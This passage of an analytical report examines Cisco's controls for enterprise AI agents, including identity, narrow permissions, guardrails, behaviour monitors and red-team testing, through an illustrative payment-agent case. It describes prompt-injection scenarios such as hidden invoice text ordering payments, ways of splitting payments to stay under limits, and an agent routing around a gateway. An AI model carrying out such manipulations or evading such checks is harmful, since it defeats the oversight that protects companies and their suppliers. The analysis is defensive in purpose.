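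In a poll, readers of The Information, a technology news publication, named data privacy and security as the top barrier to adopting AI agents. The respondents chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the concern as an invention of security vendors.

### Official statistics

Government statisticians survey far more ordinary businesses, and security is much less prominent in their results. In June 2026, 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, according to the ONS, the United Kingdom's statistics office. It found that 41% had met no barriers to adoption in the previous three months. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers, and cost affected 7% to 14% of businesses, depending on size. In an earlier ONS analysis, the top three barriers were difficulty finding a use for AI, cost and lack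 of expertise.

But the ONS survey leaves out finance and insurance, public administration, and publicly provided health and education, where worries about sensitive data are probably among the greatest. It also counts a designer's image generator and an agent with access to customers' accounts equally as AI use.

In 2025, 86% of European Union businesses without AI had never considered using it, according to Statistik Austria (2026), so they had not got as far as worrying about its risks. The other 14%, which had considered AI and decided against it, are closer to the companies Patel describes. Among these, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% concerns about data protection and privacy, according to figures from the EU's statistics office in BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. The privacy figure had risen from 49% a year earlier.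 Patel can reasonably cite it, though a company may worry about breaking privacy law without expecting an attack on its systems.

The reasons people give may also differ from what predicts adoption. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI use with the obstacles that firms reported across 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. Adoption was lower where more firms reported a mismatch between AI and the business, such as missing data or expertise, incompatible systems or a lack of usefulness. That link grew stronger over time, while the link with legal, ethical, privacy and security concerns grew weaker.

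This is the best independent evidence against Patel's ranking because it connects the obstacles with what firms did, but it does not establish causation. Cette and colleagues note that using more AI may lead firms to run into skill shortages, which could distort the comparison. Their data also end in 2025 and contain little about agents, for which security could matter more than it did for earlier forms of AI.

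American figures support Patel's case more than they first appear to. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months, 63% told the US Census Bureau that AI did not apply to what they do. Of the other reasons, privacy or security concerns and lack of knowledge were the most common, at about 22% each, while only 7% cited cost, according to Smith in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*.

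Most of the firms that see no use for AI are also not the kind Patel is talking about. In Germany, 37% of businesses used AI in 2026, but 73% of those with 250 or more employees did, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026). The many small businesses that have never thought about AI contradict a claim about companies in general, but not one about large companies that are piloting agents. The evidence so far fits a narrower version of Patel's argument, that security is one of the leading obstacles for large organisations that want to give agents important work.

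### What counts as trust

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a security concern. The security concerns in Cisco's customer survey included "agent autonomy and behavior", agents acting beyond their intended scope, and business process errors. If the furniture retailer's agent misreads an order and refunds the wrong customer, without anyone having attacked it, Pan and colleagues would call that a reliability failure, but a Cisco customer could report it as a security concern. Some of the 59% who put security first may therefore have been worried about the same thing as the engineers who put performance first.

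Data problems overlap with security in the same way. Martin (2026) reports in *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds* that Denodo, a data management company, surveyed 850 executives and found that 67% of organisations struggled with security and access controls for AI data. Cisco would call that a security problem, though the term in the article's headline is "data trust barrier". A report covered by Hale (2026) in *The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem* goes further and treats trust as entirely a data problem.

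If trust means justified confidence in what an agent will do, it has to include reliability. Patel and the engineers then nearly agree that companies hold back because they cannot be sure of the result. But this definition strengthens the claim about trust and weakens the claim about security. A guardrail can stop the retailer's agent from paying out more than $200 or sending a card number to a stranger. It does much less to ensure that a $90 refund goes to the right person, and it cannot clean up the order records the agent reads or teach staff when to overrule the agent.

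## Whether Cisco's controls can make AI agents trustworthy

Cisco's remedy treats an agent much like a new employee. The company has to know that it is there, check it before it starts, give it a manager and limit what it may do. This applies zero trust, a security approach that verifies every request and assumes no user or device is safe, to software that acts by itself. Cisco presented most of the parts together at RSAC in March 2026:

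1. Find the agents. Cisco's software searches for agents and other AI systems already at work in the company, including any that nobody reported.
2. Test them. AI Defense attacks a model or application before it goes live, using prompt injection, jailbreaks and conversations of several turns.
3. Guard them at runtime. Guardrails check inputs and outputs, and a developer kit builds further policy checks into the agent's workflow.
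4. Give each agent an identity and a human owner. Duo, Cisco's login service, registers the agent and links it to an accountable employee.
5. Grant narrow, short-lived permissions. Requests to tools pass through a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which allows only what the current task needs.
6. Respond at machine speed. AI agents in Splunk sort alerts and guide staff through an incident.

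Some of this was unfinished in March. Cisco expected to release the agent that sorts alerts in June and planned to start testing the one that guides a response the same month. Cisco (2026) disclosed with its annual results that it had since bought Astrix, which secures the identities software uses to log in.

The testing step also has two levels, standard and adaptive. Chang and Varakantam (2026) explain in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that standard tests cover common weaknesses in minutes but cannot fully cover the risks of a particular company's application. In adaptive testing, the customer describes a concern in plain language, and the software devises attacks and changes tactics as the target responds. The furniture retailer could ask it to try to get a refund for a sofa that nobody bought.

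Cisco released DefenseClaw, an open-source framework for developers that combines several of these steps. It scans an agent's add-on skills, verifies the MCP servers that connect it to tools and keeps an inventory. It also tracks changes to those resources, because someone can tamper with a tool after it has passed a check. Patel told SiliconANGLE that all of Cisco's security services were automatically active whenever an agent built with OpenClaw ran in OpenShell, Nvidia's container for such agents. But in its press release that week, Cisco described the connection to OpenShell as a plan.

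### The payment agent

Raj Chopra, chief product officer of Cisco's security business, gave an example in a post for Cisco. A finance agent pays a company's vendors, and someone tries to manipulate it with a malicious prompt or an unauthorised request. The agent has a verified identity and a human owner. It may pay only approved vendors, within set amounts and during set hours, and the gateway blocks anything else before it reaches the payment system. Another layer monitors for odd behaviour, such as using the wrong tool.

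Chopra gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the furniture retailer lets such an agent make payments of up to $10,000 each to 40 approved suppliers, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays.

| Illustrative event | Identity and owner | Payment limits | Behaviour monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered agent tries to pay a supplier | Stops it, if the request goes through the gateway | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
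| Hidden text in an invoice orders $48,000 to a new account | Misses it | Stop it | May stop it |
| The same text orders five payments of $9,600 to an approved but dishonest supplier | Misses it | Miss it, without a daily total | May stop it |
| The agent pays the same $4,900 invoice twice | Misses it | Miss it | May stop it |
| The agent misreads $4,900 as $9,400 | Misses it | Miss it | Probably misses it |
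| A genuine invoice for $12,000 arrives | Allows it | Block a correct payment | Irrelevant |

The $48,000 attack shows the design at its best. Chopra's main requirement was that enforcement should not depend on the agent's cooperation, and the design meets it here because the money doesn't move even if the hidden text completely fools the agent.

The misread invoice is a harder case because the supplier is on the list, the sum is below the limit, and the agent follows its usual routine with the usual tools. The agent's identity would help the retailer later identify which agent made the payment and who was responsible for it, but the supplier would already have the extra $4,500.

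Narrower permissions could catch this mistake. Patel told SiliconANGLE that an agent should get permission only when it needs it, only for the action at hand, and lose it once the task is done. If the retailer's purchasing system issued a permission to pay $4,900 for one order, the gateway would reject a payment of $9,400. But if the amount came from the agent, the permission would contain the same error. The protection therefore depends on a separate, correct record of what the retailer owes, which Cisco's gateway cannot supply.

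### What dynamic rules demand

By August 2026, Patel regarded fixed allow and block rules as obsolete for agents. Chain of Thought summarises the alternative as guardrails that adapt while the agent works. The system monitors the agent's actions and token use, intercepts the agent when it crosses a boundary, and quarantines it if necessary.

Patel's example of an agent with inbox access shows why a fixed list can be too crude. The owner may want the agent to book a table for dinner but not to write to the board. A rule that either allows or blocks sending email gets one of these cases wrong. The company could add a list of permitted recipients, but it would soon need exceptions for new restaurants and for days when the owner did want the agent to write to the board.

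However, the payment limits are also fixed rules, and they do not weaken as the agent gets cleverer. A clever agent would have to find another route to the money, such as a forgotten password that lets it contact the bank without going through the gateway. To prevent this, the retailer needs to close that route more than it needs a subtler rule. "Obsolete" is too strong, because fixed limits provide the firmest protection in Chopra's example.

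Within those limits, a dynamic rule has to judge what the agent is trying to do. Chopra's post calls intention "the new perimeter", but Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026) found that security vendors did not agree on what intent meant. Many took it to mean detecting behaviour that drifts or that an attacker has redirected. Forrester considers that only half the definition, and says the system must also compare the agent's aim with what the user asked for, given the data, access and operations involved.

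To do this, the enforcing system must have access to the original request, track it through every tool and sub-task, and judge each action before it takes effect. A system that interprets meaning in this way will probably need a language model, which can misinterpret a request or be misled by the same hidden text as the agent. Researchers have repeatedly shown that determined attackers can get past guardrails, including some that do well in standard tests. A fixed limit also produces the same result every time, so an auditor can check it by reading it.

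Monitors can also raise false alarms. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 1,000 payments a month and gets five wrong. A monitor that catches four of the five but also flags 2% of the correct payments will raise about 24 alarms, only four of them real. Chopra describes a system that blocks odd actions right away, which would leave about 20 suppliers waiting for money they are owed. The monitor would be more useful if it sent the 24 doubtful payments to an employee. At two minutes each, checking them would take 48 minutes a month, compared with about 33 hours for all 1,000.

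Cisco can test some actions without judging the agent's intent. When an agent recommends a network repair, Cisco's Cloud Control platform first tries it on a digital twin, a working copy of the network. A bad repair shows up because the copy stops working. The same kind of test would not catch the wrong sum in the retailer's accounts, because a copy of the accounts would accept it just as the real ones do.

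### Foundation AI and the use of AI for defence

The other half of Cisco's strategy is to use AI to defend computer systems in general. In his April 2025 Cisco post, Patel introduced a security model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small for a language model. Cisco started from Llama, a model that Meta lets others adapt, and trained it further on 5 billion tokens of security material selected from 900 billion. Patel called it the industry's first reasoning model built specifically for security that was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and modify it. He wrote that it could run on one or two of Nvidia's A100 chips, compared with 32 or more of the newer H100s for a model he did not name.

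A small model is practical for defenders because they could run it on their own machines. A hospital, for example, would not have to send records of an attack to an outside company.

The results that month were good for the model's size. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), it was about level with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It scored 0.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions about cyber threats and 6.1 points higher on matching known vulnerabilities to the type of flaw behind them. It scored more than three points higher than the Llama model it was built from. According to its title, however, the report covers a base model, which is the starting point for a reasoning model.

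Cisco's team next trained a version to follow instructions, described in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), and then a reasoning version. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that the reasoning model scored 75.3% on the vulnerability-matching test, compared with 68.4% for a Llama model nine times its size and 71.2% for an OpenAI model fifteen times its size. Both larger models did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions.

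These tests measure knowledge more than the ability to do security work. Foundation AI has since drawn that distinction itself in *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026), which introduced a benchmark of 1,294 tasks that require agents to break into systems, investigate intrusions and repair real flaws. None of the 28 models on its leaderboard came first in every type of task, and none solved more than 79% of the hacking puzzles. Ten models had no results for attack, eight of them because their providers refused such tasks or did not offer them. Those ten took seven of the eight best scores for defence, so a company that chose its defensive model by attack scores would overlook most of the best candidates.

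Cisco's newer defensive projects also use general-purpose models from the large AI laboratories. In November 2026 it announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos would devise attacks for AI Defense's adaptive testing. Customers choose the target and goal but do not get open access to the model. Two weeks later Cisco (2026) launched Shirudo with OpenAI, an open-source project to protect running Linux systems until their owners can install a permanent fix. OpenAI reported that in one controlled test, a shield written by its Codex model blocked an attack on a running search service without a restart. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems*, noted that Shirudo was not yet ready for production use.

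Better defence of this kind would help Patel's argument only indirectly. It could reduce the damage when an attacker gets in, and so make a company less nervous about connecting agents to its systems, but it would not help with an agent's own errors, such as the misread invoice.

### Whether trust should come from the model

One rival view is that agents will become trustworthy mainly through the work of the companies that develop the models. The example of the retailer's payment agent partly supports this view. The retailer's expected monthly loss is the number of payments multiplied by the error rate and the average cost of an error. With 1,000 payments a month, an error rate of 0.5% and an average cost of $4,000, it loses $20,000 a month. Payment limits reduce the cost of each error, but a model that read invoices accurately enough to halve the error rate would save $10,000 a month with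 the same limits. The developer can also change how a model tends to act in situations nobody foresaw, while a limit works only where someone has set one.

Patel replies that companies cannot rely on safeguards that differ from one developer to another, and he is right about the $48,000 attack. Pan and colleagues give another reason not to depend on the developer alone. Some teams they interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break an agent that had worked well.

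To prevent or catch errors within the limits, though, the retailer still depends on the model, its own records and anyone who checks the result. Cisco also depends on developers for some of its controls, as its use of Claude Mythos shows.

### Limiting agents by design

Companies can also avoid the problem by giving agents less freedom. In 16 of the 20 cases Pan and colleagues studied, the agent followed a workflow people had laid out in advance. One agent that handles insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot change the goal. Only one team let an agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran only in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where its mistakes could not reach live systems.

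Other teams had their agents write reports for engineers to act on, or gave each agent the same access rights as its user. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately trade some capability for control. Most of these choices amount to action control, but the engineers build the limits into the agent's work instead of buying a separate system to enforce them.

The retailer could have its agent prepare each payment and an employee approve it. That would catch the misread invoice if the employee compared the sum with the order rather than just clicking "approve". The checks would also take those 33 hours a month, much of the labour the agent was supposed to save.

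Patel would agree with this as a starting point, since he has advised companies to begin with small jobs and have a human approve each action. He disagrees about where it leads, because if companies eventually run many agents for every worker, people cannot approve everything, and someone has to decide which actions can go ahead without review. Pan and colleagues partly support this, since they found that systematic security mechanisms were still an open challenge as agents moved into riskier work with outsiders. Careful design may be enough for the internal, closely supervised agents that most companies run today.

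### One vendor or common standards

Chopra sees an advantage in a single vendor supplying identity, access and behaviour controls together. But an agent may call other agents and move data through several companies' systems, so his colleague Nancy Cam-Winget, a Cisco Fellow, argues in *Building a Security Framework for the Agentic Enterprise* (2026) that its identity and authority must remain visible along the whole route. If they cannot be seen outside one vendor's product, nobody can reconstruct who authorised what. She and Flemming Andreasen therefore propose a framework with open interfaces that does not require one vendor's products.

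Cam-Winget reports a Cisco survey of 1,380 IT and security leaders in which 24% said their companies had experienced an incident in the previous year involving an AI agent or other non-human identity with improper access. Non-human identities include ordinary automated accounts, so at most 24% had an incident involving an agent. Only 9% had fully connected the activity of these identities to their systems for detecting and responding to attacks. This suggests that many companies still have basic security work to do, whichever vendor they choose.

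Patel answers the worry about dependence on Cisco partly by pointing out that the company gives some of its tools away. He wrote in 2025 that Cisco had released its security model openly because the real enemy was the attacker and the industry needed to work together. DefenseClaw is also open source. But open code alone does not make a platform easy to leave. Forrester advised buyers to reject a platform unless the vendor could prove that it was more than a bundle, with a shared data model and real connections to other companies' products. It also warned that buyers who ignore the cost of leaving may find the decision more expensive later.

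### Customer results and Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco's announcements of these controls cite no independent test of how well they work together, and no customer whose agents went into production sooner because of them. Chang and Varakantam write that customers have used AI Defense to uncover critical vulnerabilities, but give no numbers. The March press release quotes an executive at Insight, a technology reseller, and an analyst at Futurum who called Cisco's approach "well-positioned", but neither reports a result.

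Cisco uses the products itself. The announcement for its webinar *Securing Agentic AI at Enterprise Scale* (2026) describes how AI Defense and DefenseClaw protect CIRCUIT, the company's internal AI platform. This is some evidence that the controls are practical at a large company, but Cisco has unusual expertise in them and a strong incentive to make them work. It would be more useful to know how many harmful actions, and how many legitimate ones, the controls blocked at an ordinary customer.

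Without such results, Cisco's commercial interest deserves more weight. Patel told SiliconANGLE that agent security was a "multi-hundreds-of-billions" dollar market, but did not say by when or how he had arrived at the figure. Even $200 billion would be about 24 times Cisco's revenue from all its security products in the fiscal year to July 2026, which grew by only 2% to $8.2 billion. In the same year Cisco took $9.3 billion of orders for AI infrastructure from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, and recognised about $4 billion of revenue from this business.

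The gap widened in the following quarter, which ended on 24 October. Security revenue rose 7% to $2.12 billion while networking revenue rose 43% to $11.13 billion, according to Narcisi (2026) in *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle' As Agentic AI Demand Surges*. Cisco also raised its full-year forecast of AI infrastructure revenue from hyperscalers to $9 billion, up from $7.5 billion in August.

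These figures do not directly test Patel's argument, because hyperscalers build AI capacity and his argument is about the companies that use it. Cisco also does not report AI Defense revenue separately. Its finance chief attributed the quarter's security growth to network security, services that protect remote access, and Splunk. AI Defense may be selling well, but the results show no sign yet of a rush to buy the controls that Patel says companies are waiting for.
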